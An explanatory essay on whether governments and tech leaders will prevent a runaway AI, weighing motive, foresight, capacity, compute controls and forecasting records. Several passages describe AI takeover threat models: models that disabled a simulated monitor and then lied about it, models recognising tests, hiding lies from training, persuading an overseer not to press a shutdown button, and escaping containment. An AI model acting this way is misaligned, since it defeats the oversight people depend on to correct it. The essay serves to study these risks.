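# Will Those in Power Prevent a Runaway Artificial Intelligence?

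## The question and what prevention would require

A runaway artificial intelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that pursues goals its makers did not choose and that people can no longer correct or switch off. Some researchers think today's AI companies could end up making one. A common reason for doubting this is that presidents, generals and the heads of technology companies want to keep their power, which a runaway AI would take from them, so they will not let one arise.

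Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told Chinese leaders that a superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work) could usurp the power of the Communist Party. In July 2023 he said he believed they had taken the warning seriously because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence", as Dylan Butts reported in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, said in an interview for Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that all countries want to keep AI from taking over.

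The main reply is that people predict the consequences of advanced AI poorly, so those in power may not see the danger in time or know how to handle it. Some critics add that those in power may see the danger and develop the AI anyway, out of rivalry or hope of gain.

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked other researchers whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI "just fine". In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not", though he thought the question deserved more study.

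### Who the elites are

Elites here are the people whose decisions could start, speed, slow or stop the building of advanced AI: heads of government, senior officials and officers, and the heads and major owners of AI companies. They can lose power to each other as well as to a machine. A minister may lose power to a company founder, and a country that falls behind in AI may lose ground to its neighbour long before anyone loses anything to a machine. The everyday argument that elites will act because they would lose power leaves out this rivalry, since it treats them as one person.

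In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examines some consequences of having many decision-makers. Once a few developers can build a dangerous system, more will become able to over time unless someone works to prevent it. These developers will differ in how dangerous they think the system is, how much risk they will accept and what they hope to gain. Caution among most of them helps little if one careless developer can release a system alone. Carlsmith suggests this resembles the "winner's curse", the tendency of the winning bidder at an auction to be the one who overestimated the prize. Suppose ten companies study similar systems and each slightly misjudges the danger. The company that goes ahead will tend to be one that underestimated it, even if the ten estimates are right on average.

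This weakens the everyday argument, though perhaps less than it seems to. Elites have power over one another. A government, for example, can fine a company or shut it down without persuading its owner. Carlsmith himself mentions the drug industry, where being first pays well but firms have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market keep standards high.

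Not everyone near the top necessarily wants humans to stay in charge. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told CNBC that members of an elite tech "fringe" want AI to replace humans, according to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who’s going to control that power?* Nobody seems to know how many such people there are or whether any of them could act on that wish.

### Sudden escape and slow hand-over

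Researchers usually call the danger "loss of control", but they define it differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

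The higher bar suits a question about elites, because people in power could still correct the problem if a laboratory lost control of a model for an afternoon. The words "outside anyone's control" also exclude an AI that obeys a dictator. Such an AI might be a disaster for everyone else, but the dictator would keep his power, so self-interest would give him no reason to prevent it.

People could lose control of an AI suddenly, if it escaped. Carlsmith's account of how this might happen starts with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power would help those plans. Because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, such a system with a faulty goal would have reason to acquire them and to avoid correction, even if it didn't hate people. Unlike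 a crashed plane, it would work against the people trying to contain it, and it might plan better than they do.

Developers can easily train a faulty goal into an AI system, because they cannot fully predict or control what behaviour training will instil. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training runs had not revealed this fault, because going to that spot had always meant collecting the coin.

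A more capable system might also hide the difference. According to the same report, models now regularly recognise when a prompt is a test. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Such evidence covers only parts of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) found growing evidence of such abilities, but judged that the systems of mid-2026 were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control.

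People could also lose control without any AI breaking out, by willingly handing over decisions to AI little by little. This is usually called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content. If AI does the work, firms need fewer workers, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits, and ordinary people lose leverage over both.

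The people at the top may not be able to resist pressure to reduce human involvement either. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure on decision-makers at every level, and they expect those who resist to be replaced by those who do not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same trend inside companies. In its account, commerce becomes too fast for human managers to follow, and replacing them with AI looks like the only way to stay in business. Later, essential infrastructure depends so heavily on AI that switching it off, though still possible, would risk collapse.

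Neither route is scientifically established. Some experts think AI will never have the abilities it would need to escape, or that monitoring will detect the problem first. The slow route also has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, disputes the mechanisms behind the gradual scenarios. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and called the estimate highly unstable.

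The everyday argument is clearly about a sudden escape. An escaped AI looks like an enemy, and rulers know how to respond to enemies. In a slow hand-over, each person who passes decisions to an AI may become stronger by doing so, at least for a while, so the same act can both protect that person's power and give it away.

### Motive, foresight and capacity

To prevent a runaway AI, elites must want to stop it (motive), recognise the danger in time (foresight), and be able to stop it (capacity). The everyday argument addresses only motive. Even if it is right about motive, the questions of foresight and capacity remain open.

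A head of government might dread losing power to a machine and be able to close any laboratory in the country within the hour. She could still approve a dangerous system if it passed all its tests and was expected to bring cheaper medicine and a stronger army. Her dread and her police would not help if she failed to foresee the danger that the tests had missed.

A leader who foresees the danger may still be unable to prevent it. The dangerous system may belong to another country, or it may already have copied itself to computers that nobody can find. Even if she controls every computer involved, she may not know what to fix. Carlsmith distinguishes recognising a problem from solving it, using the example of developers who penalise a system for lying. They may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect, and then conclude that it is honest because they no longer catch it lying.

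Even someone who would hate to lose control can also lack enough motive to prevent it, if she wants what the risky system offers more than she wants to avoid the danger. Carlsmith's list of the attractions includes profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases and the need to keep up with a competitor. Any single decision to release a system may add only a little to the total danger, while the reward is large and arrives soon, so a person who fears the eventual outcome can still choose each release that leads to it.

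The 2008 financial crisis gives a small example of motive without the rest. It hurt a large share of the people in power, who nevertheless failed to recognise it, coordinate and prevent it, as MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) observed after what it called a shallow investigation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with a human range of abilities.)

Foresight and capacity also depend on each other, because prevention has to happen in time. A government can cancel a project on paper with a signature, but removing an AI from the banks, the power grid and the army is harder. If dependence on the AI grows each year, the capacity to remove it shrinks, and the last chance to act may come well before the danger becomes obvious.

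### How the odds combine

Some simple arithmetic shows how much it matters that prevention needs all three. The figures are an illustration and estimate nothing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that elites have the motive. Suppose that, if they have it, there is an 80% chance that they also have the foresight, and that, if they have both, there is an 80% chance that they have the capacity. Then

P(all three) = P(motive) × P(foresight, given motive) × P(capacity, given both) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

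or about 51%. Each condition looks likely, and together they are close to a coin toss. For a 90% chance of all three, each would need a chance of about 96.5%.

The words "given motive" matter in that sum because the conditions probably help one another. Rulers who fear for their position will pay people to look out for threats, and rulers who see a threat coming can prepare for it. Anyone who estimates the chance of foresight without assuming motive will pick too low a number and end up too pessimistic. Carlsmith warns of this mistake in multi-step arguments. He also warns that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final figure.

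The 51% is the chance that elites could be relied on to prevent a runaway AI if prevention were needed. The remaining 49% is not the chance of disaster, because a runaway AI may fail to appear for reasons unrelated to elites. Building safe systems may turn out to be easy, for instance, or AI may never gain the abilities it would need to escape.

Those in power might also have to step in more than once, because each new generation of systems, and each company or country able to build one, could make it necessary again. Suppose they have to step in ten times, they have a 95% chance of succeeding each time, and a single failure can't be undone. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of succeeding all ten times is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they have to step in fourteen times, the chance falls below half.

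Real occasions would hardly be independent. Many would involve the same governments, laws and testing methods, so successes and failures would tend to cluster, which raises the chance of having no failures at all. Suppose there is an even chance that the world's institutions never fail and an even chance that they fail one time in ten. Prevention still has a 95% chance on any given occasion, but the chance of ten successes rises to about 67%. With the same 95% per occasion, that chance could be as high as 95%, if one common cause decided all ten results, or as low as 50%, if no two failures could occur in the same run of ten.

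What happens on one occasion can also affect the risk on later ones. An early failure that does limited harm might frighten governments into recalls, new laws or bans, making later occasions safer. Carlsmith thinks such responses could well be enough to avert catastrophe. A series of occasions without visible failures is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the safeguards work or that the systems have become better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch.

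## The case that self-interest will make them stop it

Geoffrey Hinton does not expect governments to cooperate on most of the dangers of AI. At a Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences seminar in late 2024, he said that the major arms-supplying countries were all making autonomous weapons and would neither regulate themselves nor work together. He made an exception for the danger of AI taking over. According to Alicia Shapiro's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he argued that governments, including China's, would want to keep humans in control to preserve their own power.

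A year later, he explained his reasoning in GZERO World's *The Human Cost of AI* (2025). He said that if Chinese researchers learned how to keep an AI from wanting to take over, they would tell the Americans at once, because China does not want an AI running America either. He compared this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could still cooperate to prevent nuclear war.

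A country benefits when its enemy's autonomous weapons fail, so it has no reason to help fix them. A runaway AI would be different, because an AI that can overpower one government can probably overpower the next. On this argument, each government has a selfish reason to care about safety in its rival's laboratories, even if it dislikes and distrusts that rival.

Hinton has grown surer of this over time. In May 2023, just after he left Google, he said that everyone was "in the same boat" and so should be able to cooperate on stopping a takeover, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. By 2025 he was saying that countries would cooperate. President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI in November 2026. These are at least the kind of cooperation Hinton predicts, though jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*,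 found little detail about them in China's record of the meeting.

However, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton saw no chance of halting AI's development. He said that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has too many good uses to give up, and that no country could check what another was building without access to all its servers. He expects countries to cooperate instead on research into making a superintelligence benevolent, so that it does not want to get rid of people. He suggested to Yicai Global that each country do this research separately and share the results.

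This cooperation is much easier than the kind the everyday argument needs. A government loses little by sharing a method that protects everyone, but if it halts a project, it gives up the medicine, money and military strength the project promised. Someone has to find the method first, though, and Hinton says nobody yet knows how. If the method made AI slower or more expensive, a government might gladly give it to its rivals but hesitate to use it at home.

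### Who would want to build one?

On internet forums about AI risk, some people go further than Hinton and ask who would want to build an all-powerful AI. A dictator has no use for a superhuman rival. People in democracies distrust even well-meaning dictators, and would presumably distrust a machine in that role. Armies want drones that need less supervision, but a weapon that might attack its owner has no military value. So armies will work on control as they make weapons more autonomous, without needing to be warned about superintelligence.

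On this view, people want AI that acts on its own within limits, as trading programs already do. These programs buy and sell too fast for a human to approve each deal, but their owners fit them with kill switches and checks against absurd orders, and have strengthened these safeguards as they gave the programs more freedom. Voters similarly grant some power to many politicians and resist anyone who wants all of it.

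This is a good argument that nobody will deliberately create a runaway AI, but a company could end up with one while trying to build an obedient assistant. The trading comparison is more helpful because it describes how people keep control of software that sometimes goes wrong. They can do so as long as mistakes show up quickly and somebody can absorb the losses. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The firm needed a rescue, but the people in charge could still turn the software off without it resisting.

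Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, argued that people have a strong incentive to solve the problem of runaway AI together. She was replying to the Stanford philosopher Ken Taylor, who had compared AI with nuclear technology, which arose in wartime, and expected people to make a similar mess of it. Salamon said that if Germany had built the bomb first and conquered the world, somebody would have profited, but "if AI runs away and kills everyone, there's nobody who profits", as *Elites and AI* quotes her.

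In practice, though, people in power choose whether to accept some risk of disaster in return for a prize, not whether to accept certain death. How much risk makes sense for them depends on what they already have. Suppose a president values her present position at 100, the position an obedient superintelligence would give her at 110, and losing control to it at zero. She should refuse if the chance of losing control is above about 9%, because a 91% chance of 110 is worth about 100. Somebody whose present position is worth only 20 should accept a risk of up to about 82% for the same prize. These figures are invented, but they show why Salamon's point is most convincing for secure rulers, whose present position is already worth nearly as much to them as the prize. It is less convincing for an ambitious founder, or for a ruler who thinks a rival is about to overtake her.

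### An argument for hope

Even a secure ruler will not act on a danger that she doesn't notice. When Muehlhauser put his question about elites in 2013, he also sketched the case for answering yes. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, while noting that Shulman might not endorse the details. Slightly rearranged, it has four steps:

1. Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI.
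2. If they do, elites will probably take safety measures.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they take safety measures, they will manage the creation of AI just fine.

Muehlhauser called this a rough argument and did not accept it. He had three objections, one to each step that adds a new claim.

The usual course of AI research supports the first step. New ideas tend to need years of adjustment before they work well, and progress in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly followed smooth curves. As human-level AI approached, machines would match people on more and more tests, at shorter and shorter intervals, and this would attract attention. Researchers could also chart how good AI was getting at improving itself. Muehlhauser objected that there was still a more than 10% chance of AI arriving without visible signals. Unless elites would prepare without such signals,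 that estimate alone puts the chance of a good outcome through safety measures below 90%.

The second step relies on precedent and self-interest. Governments have taken effective measures against asteroids and spend large sums on climate change. Self-interest might also help more with AI than it has with the climate, since a country that burns coal keeps the benefit and shares the harm with the whole world, while the makers of a runaway AI would be among its first victims. Muehlhauser objected that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he too cited climate change as an example. It supports both arguments, because governments have spent a lot on it and have not stopped it.

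The last step, from safety measures to a good outcome, has the most varied support. Political and business leaders don't need to understand AI if they can pick out the best experts by simple cues such as Nobel Prizes. The easiest kind of AI to build may be one whose autonomy people can easily adjust. Early AI systems could help solve the safety problems of later ones, and countries might avoid an arms race. Muehlhauser, however, thought the safety measures would probably be insufficient.

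Thirteen years later, the first step looks good, because warning signs are easy to find and some companies even announce them. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. But one of the reasons originally given for expecting AI's approach to be visible now looks weak. It assumed that if AI succeeded, the researchers of the day would understand why. Hinton told GZERO World that researchers understand the program that lets an AI learn, but not what the AI extracts from its data. He compared this to a physicist who knows why a falling leaf flutters but cannot predict where it will land. Officials can therefore see that AI is becoming more capable, but no one can tell them what a particular system will do.

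Hinton's 2024 physics prize was an unusually direct test of the idea about Nobel Prizes. Any leader who looked for a laureate in the field would have found him warning of an AI takeover. Yet in November 2026 he told the American interview programme *Firing Line* that politicians did not really understand the threat and that in a few years it might be too late, according to the Chinese translation in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). He said that they were working on other problems, such as discrimination and lost jobs, and that the people advising governments were mostly those who own AI companies. The interviewer reminded him that Fei-Fei Li, another eminent AI researcher, thinks talk of extinction is overblown and distracting. A leader who consulted both would get conflicting advice and could not tell from the prize which of them is right.

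Hinton said that many Chinese officials understand the danger more deeply than their Western counterparts, and he praised the engineering backgrounds of China's leaders, as Chang and Hsiao reported in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*. If he is right, foresight varies a good deal among elites, and a warning that moves one government may not move another.

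### Better judgement and easier problems first

Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic than Muehlhauser, and *Elites and AI* collects his reasons. People had surprised him by avoiding disasters. More than 10,000 nuclear weapons existed, but countries had used only two in war, and assassinations of political leaders were far rarer than one might expect. He also thought AI threatens people alive today, so even leaders with no interest in the distant future would want to prevent a disaster. He expected information about the danger to keep spreading, and he believed the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, increasingly so.

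The claim about rationality drew the most criticism, and it is the weakest of these. Winning an election or building a company is much better evidence of skill at those tasks than of good judgment about an unfamiliar technology, especially if the person rose to power through confidence. Sinick reasonably answered that leaders have advisers, that advisers listen to scientists, and that concern about AI would soon spread among scientists. The last prediction has largely come true.

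Sinick also expected people to check risks more carefully than they once did. As far as he knew, the Manhattan Project's physicists did little double-checking before dismissing the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The formal report on the question is dated August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, though it presumably elaborates on earlier calculations. Another participant in the discussion doubted that people had become more careful since. He thought that report was written out of real curiosity about the answer, whereas he regarded a much later safety review of an American particle collider as public relations.

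Sinick argued that humanity would deal with the risk about as well as anyone could hope, but he did not say that the risk was low. Even if people fully recognised the danger and banned the technology, the ban might fail at some point in the next 10,000 years.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw reason for optimism even if leaders are not wise. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that before people face each harder control problem, they will have practised on slightly easier ones in which failure would do only slightly less harm. Developers would also have a financial reason to improve control, because customers do not want an AI that does the wrong thing. As long as control remains unsatisfactory, he argued, the incentive to improve it is comparable to the incentive to make AI more capable, and it becomes very strong if control is very bad.

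He applied similar reasoning to a gradual loss of control. He thought humans would be very unlikely to keep control of the economy once they did a negligible share of the world's work. But he expected serious observers to see this coming well in advance, and governments to have time to study what to do.

Christiano called this his main scenario and also listed ways it could go wrong. The commercial argument is persuasive for faults that customers notice, since a coding assistant that deletes files loses its buyers within days. But customers have no such reason to avoid an assistant that behaves well now and would behave badly if it had more power, because it looks to them like a good product.

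Engineers would learn a great deal from the practice that Christiano describes, which would raise the odds of success, but it could still fail to prepare them for the most important step. Suppose each new system is 10% better than the last at evading correction. Although progress is gradual, at some point one of these improvements takes AI from just failing to escape to just succeeding. Engineers can study every failure before that point and repair the system, but they may not be able to repair anything afterwards.

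### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

Predictions of disaster often assume that everybody will carry on as before. Stefan Schubert, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), called this error "sleepwalk bias" and argued that it makes forecasters too gloomy, since people who see a disaster coming usually do something about it. His examples include the year 2000 computer bug, predictions that resources would run out, and Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution.

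Schubert gave two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how millions of people will respond to it. People also confuse warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts, with predictions, which should take everyone's reactions into account. Someone who wants to be heard has a reason to blur the two, because "there will be a disaster" moves people more than "there would be a disaster if we did nothing" when everyone knows that we will do something. If the first statement moves people to prevent the disaster, it turns out to be false.

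The Marx example is closest to the question about elites, since it concerns people who stood to lose power. In much of western Europe they gave workers votes, pensions and legal unions, and kept much of what they had. In Russia the tsar, who had the same motive and had also heard plenty of warnings, conceded too little and lost everything in 1917.

Readers of Schubert's essay offered counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month after the crisis began to prevent the First World War, and failed. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many of its lifeboats left partly empty. Schubert answered that he had never claimed people always wake up in time, only that others on average overestimate how often they will sleepwalk into disaster. Testing that claim would take a fair sample of past warnings, with a record of which disasters people averted, which happened, and which were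 never going to happen. Schubert did not have such a sample, and memorable cases on either side are a poor substitute for one.

His list of conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk may be more useful. The disaster may come too fast. It may be uncertain or hard to observe, and his examples here are the 2008 financial crisis and possibly AGI. People may see it but give priority to more immediate concerns. Conflict or free-riding may get in the way, as in 1914, or the problem may turn out to be technically harder than it looked. A slow, obvious danger with a known remedy would meet none of these conditions. The year 2000 bug came close to being such a danger, since everyone knew the deadline and programmers understood the repair. A runaway AI could meet all five conditions. So sleepwalk bias is a good reason to distrust stories in which nobody reacts to AI, but a weaker reason to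 expect the reaction to work.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, applied the optimistic reading to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He observed that in many stories about AI disaster, society either misses the danger until too late or does little about it. He saw clear signs that this was wrong, including the executive order on AI safety that President Biden had just signed. He expected substantial regulation anyway, so he urged people worried about AI to focus on making the rules good.

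President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. This shows that a government can react to a danger and then undo the reaction, though one reversal does not refute a forecast about how a whole society will respond over many years. Schubert had also seen that if gloomy predictions can prevent what they predict, optimistic ones can too, by persuading people that others will take care of the danger.

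### Chips and data centres

Elites who wanted to stop a dangerous AI project could target the equipment and companies it depends on. Companies train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A government could cut off that electricity without understanding the AI's goals. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A handful of companies train the leading models, and each has offices, bank accounts and staff within reach of some country's police.

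There is some evidence that these levers work. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* reports that a chip shortage forced the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K3 to suspend new paid subscriptions. It also lists the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which lets an American president direct private industry, against the AI company Anthropic. But it notes that the Chinese company Meituan has trained a model on domestic chips, so a country that loses access to foreign chips may find a way to carry on.

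The bigger difficulty is that the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. The order that encouraged Barnett required companies to report any training run that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models his company released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. A rule meant for the most powerful models would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing used in his company's training had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders cannot measure it well.

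Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient every year. If this continues, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations in one year, and 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

To see what this means for an inspector, suppose that a developer is willing to train for 100 days on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Suppose also that training uses 40% of this capacity, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment.

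| When | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | about 29,000 | about 40 megawatts |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 4,800 | about 7 megawatts |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 800 | about 1 megawatt |

A government can find a 40-megawatt data centre from its electricity contract. A one-megawatt data centre could fit inside an ordinary office building, and many companies and universities could afford one. Better chips would further reduce the power needed. To keep the same ability out of reach for two years, a government would have to lower its limit 36-fold, and it would soon be inspecting thousands of firms with no interest in superintelligence.

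But the table tracks a fixed level of ability, and the most dangerous systems may be far more capable than today's. If a runaway AI would take a hundred times more computing than current models, then for several years only the largest companies could build one, and governments could concentrate on them. Limits on chips would probably also slow the gains in efficiency, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If restrictions made one year of progress take two, the 10^26 operations would fall only to 1.7 × 10^25 in that time.

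Published models also weaken the lever. The best models that anyone can download trail the leading ones by months, and using a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. If a leading company built a dangerous system, a government might have less than a year before anyone could download a comparable one. After that, it would be trying to recall copies from private computers all over the world.

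Cutting the power also works better against a project that is still building a superintelligence than against the finished system. Hinton gave the One Decision podcast two reasons to doubt that a big red button would work. An AI much more persuasive than any human could talk the person in charge out of pressing it. And if the AI already decides which data centre does which job, it may be able to interfere with whatever the button is supposed to do.

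So governments could probably stop a dangerous project today, if they knew which one it was. Their motive isn't much in dispute either. Even the cryptographer Wei Dai, one of the pessimists in *Elites and AI*, expects that elites may well rush to slow AI down at the last minute, though they will probably be too late. The argument therefore depends mostly on foresight. Warning signs must arrive while a dangerous project still needs a building that an inspector can find, and they must be clear enough to convince people who have a great deal to gain from continuing.

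## The case that they cannot foresee the danger well enough

People who expect elites to fail mostly doubt that elites can foresee the danger, for several reasons that are easy to confuse. Forecasters may misjudge how fast AI improves. Even a good forecaster cannot work out what a much more capable mind would do. A society may learn what a technology does only after coming to depend on it. The signs of danger may be missing, ambiguous or hidden.

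### Forecasts of AI progress

Officials who face an unfamiliar technology usually ask experts about it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years checking how well experts foresee political events. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. In later forecasting contests, Tetlock and his colleagues found that a few people do much better than the rest and stay better from year to year. They called the top 2% "superforecasters".

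*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by Tetlock, asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity. Over four months, the forecasters debated in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For four AI results, the table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

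| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four results all come from one field, and the same improvement in language models probably lay behind all of them, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The forecasters also didn't underestimate technology in general, since they expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in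 2024, and the median expert expected 0.6 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

FRI's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is closer to what a government would do. It has surveyed experts every month since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues picked 339 people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, including much-cited computer scientists, prominent economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

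AI has advanced in mathematics faster than the panel expected. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 and only about 20% by 2030, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. Superforecasters still gave only a 10% chance that another of the seven would be solved by the end of the year, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI Claude, proved another of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859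 conjecture about prime numbers.

Some of this error may come from the prize rules. The institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication, so someone who expected a proof in 2029 could reasonably answer no for 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who noticed the rule, put the chance for 2027 at 2%. He still gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's figure, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had hinted that his company was close.

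In spring 2026, AI nearly reached the programming ability that forecasters expected by the end of the year, before the survey collecting their forecasts had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts and superforecasters how long a programming task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April and 3.1 hours by 8 May.

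Disagreement among a government's advisers is harder to correct for than a consistent error. If advisers always expected AI too late, the government could assume it will arrive sooner than they say. But on the Millennium question, a quarter of the panel gave at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave at most 30%. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. They found few differences between economists, computer scientists and people in industry, so a minister can't fix the problem by asking a different profession. With experts this divided, a minister who wants to believe there is plenty of time can find a distinguished expert who sincerely thinks so.

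One part of the elite, the heads of AI companies, did foresee recent progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company heads expected it slightly too soon, but anyone who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to eighteen would have forecast well. This weakens the argument that elites can't foresee AI, although company heads also have products to sell, so politicians might reasonably discount what they say.

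People who follow AI closely can also forecast well over short periods. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports on 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field, who forecast the events of 2025. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were nearly as close on a test of machine-learning research. Their forecasts of consequences were worse. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

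Elites need this second kind of forecast, since a president has little use for a prediction of next year's mathematics score unless somebody can tell her what it means for her government. A good record of predicting scores doesn't identify the people who can tell her that. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately forecasters predicted the next few years and how dangerous they thought AI was.

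AI itself might eventually help leaders foresee the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a contest between AI and human forecasters, and its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the gap as closing. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters in another contest, by a margin that chance could easily explain. But Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly", because methods that work elsewhere have underestimated it every year, whether people or machines used them. Leaders deciding whether to allow a new system also need answers to conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, and Alexander notes that AI forecasters did much worse on these about a year ago.

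### Predicting the winner without the moves

In the 1960s the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected the idea and told him that nobody could write it. Vinge later argued, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), that anyone trying to foresee events after machines become more intelligent than people has the same problem.

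Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, explains the point with chess. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not always predict its next move. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves by playing the same moves. They still had good reason to think it would play well enough to win. People can therefore be quite sure that a stronger player will win without knowing how.

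A security team trying to contain a superintelligence can list the ways it might escape and block each one, but the list will leave out any that only a better strategist would think of. The team may then honestly report that it knows of no way out, even though one exists.

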